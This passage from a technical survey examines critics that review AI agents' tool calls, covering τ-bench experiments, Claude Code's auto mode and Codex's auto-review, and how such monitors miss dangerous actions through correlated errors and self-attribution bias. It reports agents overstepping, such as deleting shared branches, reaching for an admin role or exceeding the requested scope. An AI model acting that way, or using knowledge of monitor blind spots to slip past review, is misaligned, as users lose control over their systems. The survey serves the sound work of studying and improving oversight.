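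log(odds of success) = β₀ + β₁*d*₁ + β₂*d*₂.

For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing state-changing call reduced the odds of success by 96% (β₁ = −3.32, an odds ratio of about 0.04), while each extra or missing call of the other kind reduced them by 19%. Across the three models, the reduction for state-changing calls was 87–96% on airline tasks and 55–92% on retail tasks, compared with 1–19% for other calls. State-changing calls made up only 14–18% of all steps.

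This result is partly due to how τ-bench scores runs. Success depends mainly on the final database, which only state-changing calls can alter, so a needless lookup can't cause a failure by itself. The regression also includes only the number of calls, not their arguments. If an agent looks up the wrong customer and then cancels that customer's order, it has made the usual number of lookups, so the regression can't show that the mistaken lookup led to the failure.

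SABER acts on these findings in three ways. Before a state-changing call, a second model restates the call in plain language, with its preconditions and intended effects, for the user to confirm. If the user objects, the actor revises the call, and the program runs the actor's next action without another confirmation, to avoid an endless loop. SABER also inserts a short reminder of the main rules before state-changing calls. It summarizes the conversation in blocks and keeps only those relevant to the user's latest message.

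Cuadron and colleagues tested SABER with Claude Sonnet 4 playing the user. They found mistakes in τ-bench's reference answers, such as exchanging an item for an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids. They released a corrected version of the benchmark. The table shows the average success rate over three runs, without and with SABER.

| Actor | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
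|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% → 63.3% | 58.5% → 78.2% | 64.3% → 71.6% | 66.9% → 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% → 62.6% | 78.9% → 82.0% | 77.1% → 76.5% | 81.4% → 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% → 56.0% | 72.1% → 80.3% | 73.3% → 78.3% | 82.3% → 81.0% |

Qwen3 gained on every version. GPT-5 gained 17 points on the original airline tasks but only 3 on the corrected ones, where it already succeeded 79% of the time. This fits the break-even rule, since a reviewer has fewer errors to correct when the actor is reliable.

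The confirmations account for only part of the gain. On the corrected airline tasks, Qwen3's success rose from 58.0% to 68.7% with confirmations, to 68.0% with reminders and to 78.7% with both. On the corrected retail tasks, it rose from 66.9% to 80.5% with confirmations and to 80.8% with reminders, but only to 77.7% with both. Reminders helped about as much as asking the user, even though they don't check anything. Tests of a critic for state-changing calls should therefore also measure the effect of a reminder placed before the same calls.

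A simulated user also has an advantage over a critic because it has the task instructions and so knows what the customer wants, while a critic has to infer this from the conversation. A real user knows this too, but may approve requests without reading them, especially if they arrive about every six turns. Cuadron and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users simplify the variety of human feedback.

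Their experiments have no version of SABER that reviews every call, so they don't show what is lost by exempting reads. (Some coding products draw the line differently, running commands in a sandbox and reviewing only those that need to go outside it.)

### Weighing a call by the harm it could do

State-changing calls differ greatly in the damage they can cause, so deleting a customer database is likely to need review but switching on a phone's Wi-Fi is not. Tang and Zhan's *Verify What Matters* (2026), which Dai and Huang cite, is about allocating a limited number of checks according to counterfactual downstream harm, meaning the later damage from a call compared with what would have happened otherwise.

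The break-even rule extends naturally to harm. Suppose a call has a probability *p* of being wrong and would cause a loss *L* if it ran. Review repairs a wrong call with probability *h* and spoils a right one with probability *r*, at a loss of *S*. If the review itself costs *c*, it is worthwhile when

*p* · *h* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *r* · *S* + *c*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of an agent's payments are wrong, and that review corrects 40% of those and needlessly delays 5% of the others. If each needless delay costs the user $1, each review costs $0.01, and a wrong payment loses the whole amount, then review is worthwhile for payments above about $7. The $30 transfer to Daniel would be worth reviewing. A single rule for all state-changing calls would not take the amount into account.

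The loss is often much harder to estimate than it is for a payment. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* proposes a Blast Radius Score, which combines how sensitive the affected resource is, what the action does to it, how far the effects spread and how much recovery would cost. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, attacks succeeded against two agents at the same rate, 20%, but one agent did 89 times as much damage as the other by this score. The pilot tested attacks rather than honest mistakes, but two critics with the same rate of false acceptance could also let through very different amounts of harm.

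Most benchmarks used to test critics would not show the benefit of focusing review on expensive mistakes. τ-bench, for example, counts a task as failed whether the agent refunds $3 too much or $3,000 too much, so a rule that focuses on expensive mistakes can score no better than choosing calls at random.

### Sending doubtful calls to a stronger critic

A fast check can also decide which calls need a slower one, and TwinCheck uses ordinary code for this. Of the 3,665 decisions in Dai and Huang's two tests, the code skipped 2,192 because they met none of its evidence conditions, 1,119 because they were final replies or questions to the user, and 283 because the run had already used its one replacement. The language-model critic reviewed the remaining 71. Each review took 9.2 seconds, which averages to less than 0.2 seconds per decision over all 3,665. But the critic reviewed nothing in 100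 of the 171 runs in which the actor failed.

The cheap check can instead be a small model that gives each call a score. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, analyse this arrangement for reasoning tasks, with a cheap, noisy check and a costly, reliable one. They prove that the best policy has two thresholds. Applied to tool calls, with a score *s* and thresholds *a* < *b*, the rule is:

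- if *s* ≥ *b*, run the call;
- if *s* ≤ *a*, reject it;
- otherwise, send it to the stronger critic.

If a share *q* of calls falls between the thresholds, the average cost is the cost of the cheap check plus *q* times the cost of the strong one. Kiyani and colleagues find that the value of the cheap check depends on its calibration and sharpness. If its scores are calibrated, 90% of the calls scored 0.9 are right. If it is sharp, most scores are near 0 or 1, so few calls go to the strong check. Their algorithm adjusts the policy as cases arrive and controls both kinds of error without assumptions about the cases or either model.

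The first critic's calibration matters because any wrong call it confidently accepts runs without reaching the stronger critic. Suppose that, out of 100 wrong calls, the first critic confidently accepts 10, rejects 50 and sends 40 to the stronger critic. If the stronger critic catches 90% of those 40, 14 wrong calls still run: the 4 it misses and the 10 it never received, which would run even if it were perfect.

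Ma and colleagues' critics show how this could happen. When the source of the correct value was hidden, they usually gave a visible wrong value a higher score. Their scores also differed so much in scale that a developer would have to set *a* and *b* separately for each critic, using calls like those that critic will review.

*Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested selective checking on mathematics problems. Accuracy was 76.3% when a second pass checked only selected answers and 75.5% when it checked all of them, and selective checking caused fewer harmful changes. But a longer first attempt did about as well and used fewer tokens in total. An actor given more time to reason is therefore another baseline that a selective critic of tool calls ought to beat.

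### Review by coin flip

All these rules depend on already knowing where review helps. Developers can't learn this from logs of ordinary use, because they tend to review the calls that look risky, and tasks with risky calls would fail more often anyway. Sawarni and colleagues avoided this problem by using a fair coin flip to decide whether each call got a review. In their experiment, GPT-6 Luna reviewed calls proposed by two actors, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. They ran each actor ten times on each of 114 τ-bench retail tasks and on a variant of each task, for 2,280 runs per actor. A run with several proposed calls supplied several comparisons.

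The effect of one review is the difference it makes to the final result of the task:

*b*(*H*; π) = E[*Y*(1; π) − *Y*(0; π) | *H*].

*H* is everything recorded up to and including the proposed call, and *Y* is the final result, 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Y*(1; π) is the result if the program reviews this call, and *Y*(0; π) is the result if it runs the call directly. The policy π determines which later calls the program reviews. If, given *H*, the task would succeed 62% of the time with a review of this call and 55% without, the effect *b* is 7 percentage points. Averaging *b* over all proposals of one type, such as order cancellations, gives the effect of reviewing that type of call once.

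Only one of the two results ever happens, so Sawarni and colleagues estimate the difference. A model trained on other runs predicts the chance of success with a review (*m*₁) and without one (*m*₀). With *A* equal to 1 if the coin chose review and 0 if it did not, each proposal contributes

*m*₁ − *m*₀ + 2*A*(*Y* − *m*₁) − 2(1 − *A*)(*Y* − *m*₀).

Suppose the predicted chance of success is 0.60 with review and 0.50 without it, the coin chooses review, and the task succeeds. The proposal then contributes 0.10 + 2 × 0.40 = 0.90. If the task had failed, it would have contributed 0.10 − 2 × 0.60 = −1.10. Neither number is a believable estimate of review's effect by itself, but the average over many proposals is. Because the coin is known to be fair, poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

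A developer also needs to know what a standing rule would achieve. Let π_G be the policy of reviewing every call of type *G* and no others, π₀ the policy of never reviewing, and *V* the expected result under a policy. The gain of the review policy is

gain(*G*) = *V*(π_G) − *V*(π₀).

The combined effect of several reviews isn't simply the effect of one review multiplied by the number of reviews, because a review can change which calls the actor proposes next, and a later review may catch an error that an earlier one missed.

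Estimating the gain from the randomized runs is harder, because few of those runs happen to follow any particular policy. In a run with ten proposals, ten coin flips match a given policy only once in 1,024 times. Sawarni and colleagues instead correct the result of every run:

*V*(π) = E[*Y* + Σ (π(*H*) − *A*) · *b*(*H*; π)].

The sum covers all the proposals in a run, and π(*H*) is 1 if the policy would review the call and 0 otherwise. The formula adds the effect of each review that the policy would have made but that didn't happen because of the coin flip. It subtracts the effect of each review that happened only because of the coin flip. The formula requires a model of *b*, which in this case was a weighted sum of 24 features, including the proposed tool, earlier errors and whether the customer had confirmed. If that model is wrong, the estimated gain can be wrong.

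### What the randomized reviews showed

Sawarni and colleagues checked the estimates for the nine policies that each reviewed one type of call, all of which had positive estimated gains for GPT-5 nano on the retail tasks. They tested each policy in 456 new runs, and all nine measured gains were also positive. The two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlapped for every policy, and for eight of the nine the measured gain fell inside the interval estimated from the coin flips. One randomized experiment of 2,280 runs gave similar results to more than 4,000 runs that tested the policies one by one. Both methods use never reviewing as the baseline, so they don't show how much smaller each policy's gain is than the gain from reviewing every call.

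Among GPT-5 nano's state-changing calls, single reviews had a clear effect for order cancellations and changes to the items in an order, but for changes of payment method the interval included zero. Among its calls that read data, review helped with those that identified the customer or retrieved order details, so a policy that exempted all reads would have missed these gains.

The case for exempting reads from review seems stronger with Claude Haiku 5.5, because reviewing them had almost no effect on average. Lookups of account details were an exception.

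Sawarni and colleagues ran a second test on ToolSandbox, which simulates a phone, with 3,096 runs per actor. The benchmark gives partial credit, so they measured effects in points of its score. Reviewing one of GPT-5 nano's calls for time and calculations raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that category, reviewing a call that builds a timestamp from a date and time raised it by an estimated 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). Each estimate is the effect of reviewing one call when later calls still had an even chance of review, so a policy of reviewing all such calls could have a different effect.

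A call that builds a timestamp changes nothing on the phone, so SABER and ProvenanceGuard would both let it run unchecked. But a later call may use the timestamp to create a reminder. The date is then a long number, and a critic that reviews only this later call would have to decode it to detect a wrong date.

The timestamp result is tentative. Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 groups of calls on ToolSandbox and did not correct the intervals for the number of comparisons. If review had no effect anywhere, we would expect two or three of the 49 intervals to exclude zero by chance. The interval for timestamps corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, while the simplest correction for 49 comparisons would require about 0.001, though that correction is strict for overlapping groups like these. Estimates for rarely used tools are much less certain, and those for converting seconds into hours and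 minutes range from substantial harm to substantial benefit. Sawarni and colleagues recommend using the results to choose targets for new trials, with the comparisons specified in advance.

Both actors were also small models that used little reasoning. GPT-5 nano ran at minimal effort and Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort, while their reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, ran at high effort. Sawarni and colleagues note that frontier models may have saturated these benchmarks, and that it is not yet known whether the effects shrink as actors improve. The study measured only task results, so a developer choosing between two policies with similar gains would still have to count the reviews each one requires and measure how long they take.

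On ToolSandbox, the reviewer also had better information than the actor. It received the rules for using the phone's functions and the results of automatic checks on the arguments. In some versions of the tasks, the researchers scrambled the tools' names or documentation, and the reviewer got the relevant rules while the actor still saw the scrambled text. Some of the measured benefit may therefore come from documentation that the developer could have given directly to the actor, without a review.

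## Reviewers of actions in coding products

A coding agent edits a project's files and runs commands in a shell, the text interface to a computer's operating system. A wrong command can delete a day's work or change a live service, so coding products have usually asked the user to approve commands one at a time. Many users soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of them. Some users turn the requests off.

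Anthropic and OpenAI now offer modes in which a model answers these requests in the user's place. Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August. OpenAI released Auto-review for its agent Codex in April.

### What Claude Code's classifier receives

Anthropic calls the critic in auto mode a classifier. Tool calls that only read, such as file searches, run without it. Edits to files inside the project also run without it, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control. The classifier reviews most other calls, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Users can exempt narrow commands, such as a code formatter, but auto mode suspends any exemption broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

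For each call, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls so far. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, so that they can't persuade the classifier to allow the call, and the tool results, which may contain hostile text. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell without the results whether the agent found the ID in a search of the user's jobs or made it up. ProvenanceGuard and DEREF both depend on that information.

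When Anthropic added the missing text, the classifier did worse on a test set of real overreach. The classifier missed the fewest dangerous calls when given only the tool calls, without the user's messages, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Claude Code has since restored one piece of state to the classifier's input. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it runs `git status` before a command that would discard uncommitted work, and tells the classifier whether there is any. Ordinary code supplies this fact, as in Shan and colleagues' test of coding agents, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

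### A quick check, then reasoning

The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. If the verdict is to allow the call, it runs. Otherwise, the classifier gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and this second verdict decides. Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real calls | Dangerous calls allowed, of 52 real cases |
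|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

Dangerous calls that the quick check misses never reach the reasoning step. The reasoning step also released some dangerous calls that the quick check had flagged, which raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. These released calls make up more than half of the final misses.

The 17% comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample omits overreach that nobody noticed.

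### How it decides what the user authorised

Before approving a risky call, the classifier checks for evidence that the user authorised it. A connection to the user's goal isn't enough, and the classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server. Auto mode is meant to block this, since the user may have meant only local branches and the deletion is irreversible.

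Anthropic now sorts the rules into levels. A hard rule, such as the one against sending out private data, blocks a call whatever the user has said. Softer rules block destructive actions unless a listed exception applies or the user has described the exact action. For example, a force-push can overwrite the code's shared history, so "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise one, but "force-push this branch" does.

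If the user says "don't push", Claude Code's classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent judges that the reason for it no longer applies. But the classifier rereads the conversation for every check, so it stops enforcing the restriction if Claude Code drops that message when shortening the history.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, it recognised that a force-push was dangerous but accepted an earlier request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) as permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

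*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks based on a common kind of request in operations work. In each, a user asked for something like "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" when there were similar jobs, some belonging to other people. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that touched something the user had not authorised. In 51 of those cases, the agent had edited a project file, which auto mode's classifier doesn't review. Among the actions it did review, the classifier allowed 64 of 91 unauthorised ones and blocked 22 of 69 authorised ones.

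Ji and colleagues stress that their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The file edits also depend on the set-up, since the simulated environments kept their records in project files, which an agent could edit directly if it couldn't find the usual command. Still, the result for reviewed actions suggests that the classifier has trouble when cancelling a job is routine and the danger lies only in which job the agent cancels.

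### Auto mode against human reviewers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the new default mainly by comparing auto mode with people. In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

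Auto mode allowed only six of the commands that testers stopped. Requiring approval from both would therefore have reduced the number missed from 116 to 110, but kept all the interruptions.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. The experiment also measured only missed dangerous commands, not false rejections. And the commands were clearly dangerous, unlike those in Ji and colleagues' tasks.

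Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve calls by hand may do different work, so the difference may not be entirely due to the classifier.

### Codex and the sandbox boundary

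Codex relies first on a sandbox, which limits what a command can do regardless of why the model issued it. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in its workspace and run local commands, but it has no network access. Anything beyond these limits needs approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, describes a separate agent that gives or refuses this approval. This reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low level of reasoning.

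The reviewing agent has more information than Claude Code's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it receives the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their results, and the exact request, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts with read-only checks, though it rarely does.

After a denial, the main agent gets the reviewer's reason and an instruction not to reach the same outcome by another route. It must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. A user who disagrees can approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer still checks it and can refuse again. (Claude Code also returns the reason for a block, and normally goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or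 20 in a session.)

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| Step | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Denied, then continued by a safer path | 4 |
| Denied, then stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 interruptions instead of 3. That is much more convenient, but it doesn't show that the reviewer detects bad actions, because a program that approved everything would have caused no interruptions. OpenAI tested detection on invented cases of overreach, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, because its own traffic contains too few dangerous cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the invented cases.

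### What a denial means when bad actions are rare

The rarity of dangerous actions also affects how to read the seven denials. Let *p* be the share of reviewed calls that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong calls that the critic denies, and *r* the share of correct calls that it denies. Then

share of denials that are justified = *p* · *d* / (*p* · *d* + (1 − *p*) · *r*).

Suppose, hypothetically, that 0.1% of calls are wrong, and that a critic denies 90% of wrong calls and 0.5% of correct ones. Out of 10,000 calls, it denies 9 of the 10 wrong ones and about 50 of the 9,990 correct ones. Roughly 85% of its denials are mistakes, although it judges more than 99% of calls correctly. If 5% of calls were wrong, about 90% of the same critic's denials would be correct.

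The snapshot doesn't show which situation Codex is in. The next table shows what mix of correct and wrong calls would produce seven denials in 720 reviews at three invented false-rejection rates, again assuming that the reviewer denies 90% of wrong calls.

| False-rejection rate | Wrong calls among the 720 | Justified denials | Mistaken denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.0 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5% | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
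| 0.9% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

The last row may be realistic. In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1%. If the users were right every time, its false-rejection rate was 0.9%. But Anthropic's experiment showed that people approve almost anything, so some of the reviewer's denials were probably justified.

Denials alone don't show that a critic is useful. Anthropic reports that about 10% of auto mode sessions at the software company Gusto include a denial, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the published false-rejection rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless reviewed calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken denial. Someone has to read the denied calls to find out whether the denials were correct.

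Some actions are blocked because the reviewer fails to give a usable verdict. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, asked Qwen3.5-9B to review requests and justify each verdict in a fixed format. The model gave no usable verdict in 117 to 124 of 160 cases, and the program blocked every one of them. Counting these failures as denials would have made the model look like a strict critic.

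Adding a second critic can also do more harm than good if the first leaves few errors to catch. In the same work, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved only one of 1,215 requests. When a second model also had to approve, it caught that error but rejected 171 legitimate requests.

A critic can be worth having even if most of its denials are mistaken, provided that a mistaken denial usually leads to only one retry, as it does in Claude Code.

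### Permitted and meant

An action can be permitted without being what the user meant. A user who has authorised payments of up to $100 to friends has permitted a $30 transfer to Daniel, but if they asked the assistant to request $30 from Daniel, the transfer isn't what they meant. A user may also want a stalled release to go through without having authorised the agent to use a colleague's password.

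The reviewers in both products mainly check whether the user has authorised a call, and only for calls that could do serious harm. OpenAI says its reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones with sufficient authorisation from the user. It treats the user's intent as evidence of that authorisation. A harmless command that the user never wanted passes, and an unwanted edit inside the project normally goes unreviewed. ProvenanceGuard, by contrast, would stop even a harmless call if it would change something and its arguments had no basis in the request.

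Whether the user authorised a call and whether the user wanted it are questions that often have the same answer. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the call, which the user had neither authorised nor wanted.

Models can judge well whether an action is authorised when the permission is written down. Jing and colleagues kept each operation fixed and changed only the evidence of authorisation, for example by revoking the grant. Qwen3.5-27B was right in all 160 test cases. Users of coding agents rarely provide such clear evidence. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on paired tasks with and without a statement of what it was authorised to do. It overstepped in 17.1% of the tasks without the statement and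 in none of those with it. A critic would therefore be needed most in sessions where the user's messages contain little evidence of what is authorised.

Much of what frustrates developers is not a matter of permission. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected what the agent had done. The agent misread the developer's intent in 27% of these episodes and went beyond the stated scope in 10%. In one case, a developer asked for pagination (separate pages) and the agent built infinite scrolling instead, an edit that neither product is designed to stop.

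The largest category, at 38%, was breaking an explicit constraint. Auto mode could enforce some constraints, such as "don't push", but not a request to keep a change small. Only about a tenth of the episodes involved more than lost effort or trust, so leaving the rest to the developer is defensible. But a low rate of dangerous actions is then weak evidence of how often the agent does what the user wants.

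A command can also be exactly what the user asked for and still have effects nobody wanted. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to run `make migrate`, a script that updates a database but also deletes three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, and nothing in the request or the command could have revealed the deletion.

Caper, a critic developed by Wu and colleagues, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. A language model then compares a summary of the effects with the user's task, and the program either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. In this case, the critic detected that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration.

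Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks with a harmful script and 102 otherwise identical tasks with a harmless one. When the critic saw only the conversation, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions, and 17.6% of the harmful ones still ended in damage. When it also saw the observed effects, these figures fell to 1.0% and 7.8%. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code reduced the share of harmful tasks that ended in damage from 62.7% to 6.9%. That comparison used other companies' models as both agent and critic, so it doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic runs it. The tasks also suit Caper, because Wu and colleagues hid the harm in the scripts. Caper works only for effects that it can contain and reverse. A trial run of a command that sends an email or changes a remote database would itself do the damage, so Caper cuts off the network, and the critic can judge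 only the attempt.

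## When critic and actor make the same mistakes

A shared blind spot is a kind of error that the actor makes and the critic fails to see, for a common cause. Suppose again that a user wants to request $30 from Daniel, the actor proposes `money_transfer`, and the critic approves it. Any of these causes could be responsible:

- The actor and the critic are the same model, which misreads "request" in the same way both times.
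- They are different models, but similar training has led both to the same misreading.
- Both receive a shortened history that has lost the user's sentence and kept only a note about "$30 and Daniel".
- The developer described `money_transfer` as a tool that "settles amounts with a contact", which would mislead any reader.
- The critic would have chosen `money_request` if asked, but the actor's proposal or its explanation swayed the verdict.

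Replacing the critic with another model might cure a misreading, but it can't restore a missing sentence.

### The arithmetic of correlated errors

Suppose the actor gets a call wrong with probability *p*, and the critic gives a wrong verdict with probability *q*. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, then

*P*(both err) = *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and only *pq* remains. The table shows what happens to 100 calls when *p* and *q* are both 20%.

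| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calls that the critic accepts, of 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Correct calls that the critic rejects, of 80 | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong verdicts in total | 20 | 20 |

The correlated critic misses 60% of the actor's errors instead of 20%. Its overall accuracy is still 80%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not notice the difference.

Dividing the formula by *p* gives the share of the actor's errors that the critic misses:

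share missed = *q* + ρ√(*q*(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)/*p*).

If *q* and ρ stay the same, the critic misses a larger share of the actor's errors as the actor improves. With *q* at 20% and ρ at 0.3, the critic misses 44% of the actor's errors when the actor is wrong 20% of the time, and 72% when it is wrong 5% of the time.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the overlap of errors directly, because a judge from a different model helps only if its errors differ from the worker's. A raw count of agreement exaggerates the overlap. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of items. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a standard correction called error consistency:

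*k* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

Here *c*_obs is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *c*_exp is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. In the right-hand column of the table, *c*_obs is 84% and *c*_exp is 68%, so *k* is 0.5. *k* equals ρ whenever the two error rates are equal.

### Similar mistakes in different models

Most measurements of correlated errors come from exam questions, not tool calls. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. For 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.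 Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of ρ. They matter most for a critic that works out its own answer and compares it with the actor's, since it will accept a wrong call if it has made the same mistake. Shared mistakes are probably rarer with argument values, which can be wrong in many more than three ways. In Ma and colleagues' tests, for example, the deriver seldom arrived at the actor's wrong value independently. Choosing among a few tools is more like answering a multiple-choice question, so wrong-tool errors may coincide more often.

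Goel and colleagues tested whether models judge answers from similar models more favorably. Nine models judged 39 models' free-text answers to exam questions without an answer key. The researchers calculated each judge's similarity to each model from their answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions, correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy could explain part of this, because more accurate models also tend to be more similar to a capable judge, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version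 (51% against 41%).

They also found, across 130 models, that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and results for newer ones are mixed. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models check agents' work against lists of requirements. The errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both make, and each model is wrong 20% of the time, the overlap would be 11% if their errors were independent and 43% if the correlation between them (ρ) were 0.5. On those assumptions, the correlation was modest.

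*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports much closer agreement between judges of different kinds. The errors of Jev, one of the scoring models that Ma and colleagues used as critics, correlated with those of ordinary language models, and these models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. Possible causes include overly literal reading, unstated grading conventions and similar training, but the data can't separate them. Confident errors may also be the most likely to come from a misreading that many models share.

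### Models judging their own work

A model can fail to correct an error in its own output yet correct the identical error when a user or a tool supplies it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured this blind spot at 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). The models evidently could correct many of these errors but did not do so unprompted.

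A related problem for critics is that a model can judge an action less accurately in the conversation where it produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same action both in a new conversation, where it appeared as text to review, and in the conversation where the model had just produced it. When GPT-5 rated its own patches for software bugs, the AUROC for telling working patches from broken ones was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the rating came one turn after the patch, and 0.89 when both came in the same turn. Scores in the original conversation rose more for broken patches than for working ones. In a simulation with email tools, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and at 0 in the original one.

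Telling a model that it had written the action usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of 10. The action's position in the conversation mattered far more, and allowing more reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. The bias was also weaker, and often absent, when a model rated another model's actions in the same format. A developer who tests a self-reviewing critic on a stored set of other models' calls could therefore overestimate how well it will work. Moving the call into a new conversation avoids the bias, and the main drawback is that the critic can no longer reuse the actor's cached computation.

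Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answer over an equally good one from another model. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) compared four judges of simulated complaint handling and found strong self-preference in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B but much less in GPT-5. However, a judge may prefer its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it to judge.

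In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated earlier experiments to separate self-preference from uncertainty. Where a judge had compared its own wrong answer with a better one, they replaced its answer with another model's equally wrong answer. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers to reading questions an average vote of 35.3%. After subtracting the vote it gave the substitutes, only 6.5 percentage points could be due to self-preference. Across 16 models and nine datasets, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

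*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar result for advanced mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble finding errors in its own answers, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's answers. Some mistakes are hard for any model to detect, and a critic from another company may be no better at catching them unless it is more capable than the actor.

### Agreement bias

Some judges approve too much regardless of whose work they judge. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call this agreement bias. They had models from several families judge about 1,300 recorded agent runs. The agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash on websites and UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialized in operating screens, on desktop computers.

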